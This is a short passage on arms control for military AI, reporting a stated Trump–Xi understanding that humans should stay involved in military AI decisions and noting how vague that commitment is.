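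An agreement between rivals could reduce that pressure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests that each country may be safer if it insists that its adversaries keep humans in control of their weapons. On 20 November 2026 the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the understanding more narrowly, as covering major strikes, and reports that neither government has explained how it will work. Bessent's statement does not specify how many humans must take part or who must appoint them, so one officer chosen for loyalty would apparently be enough.
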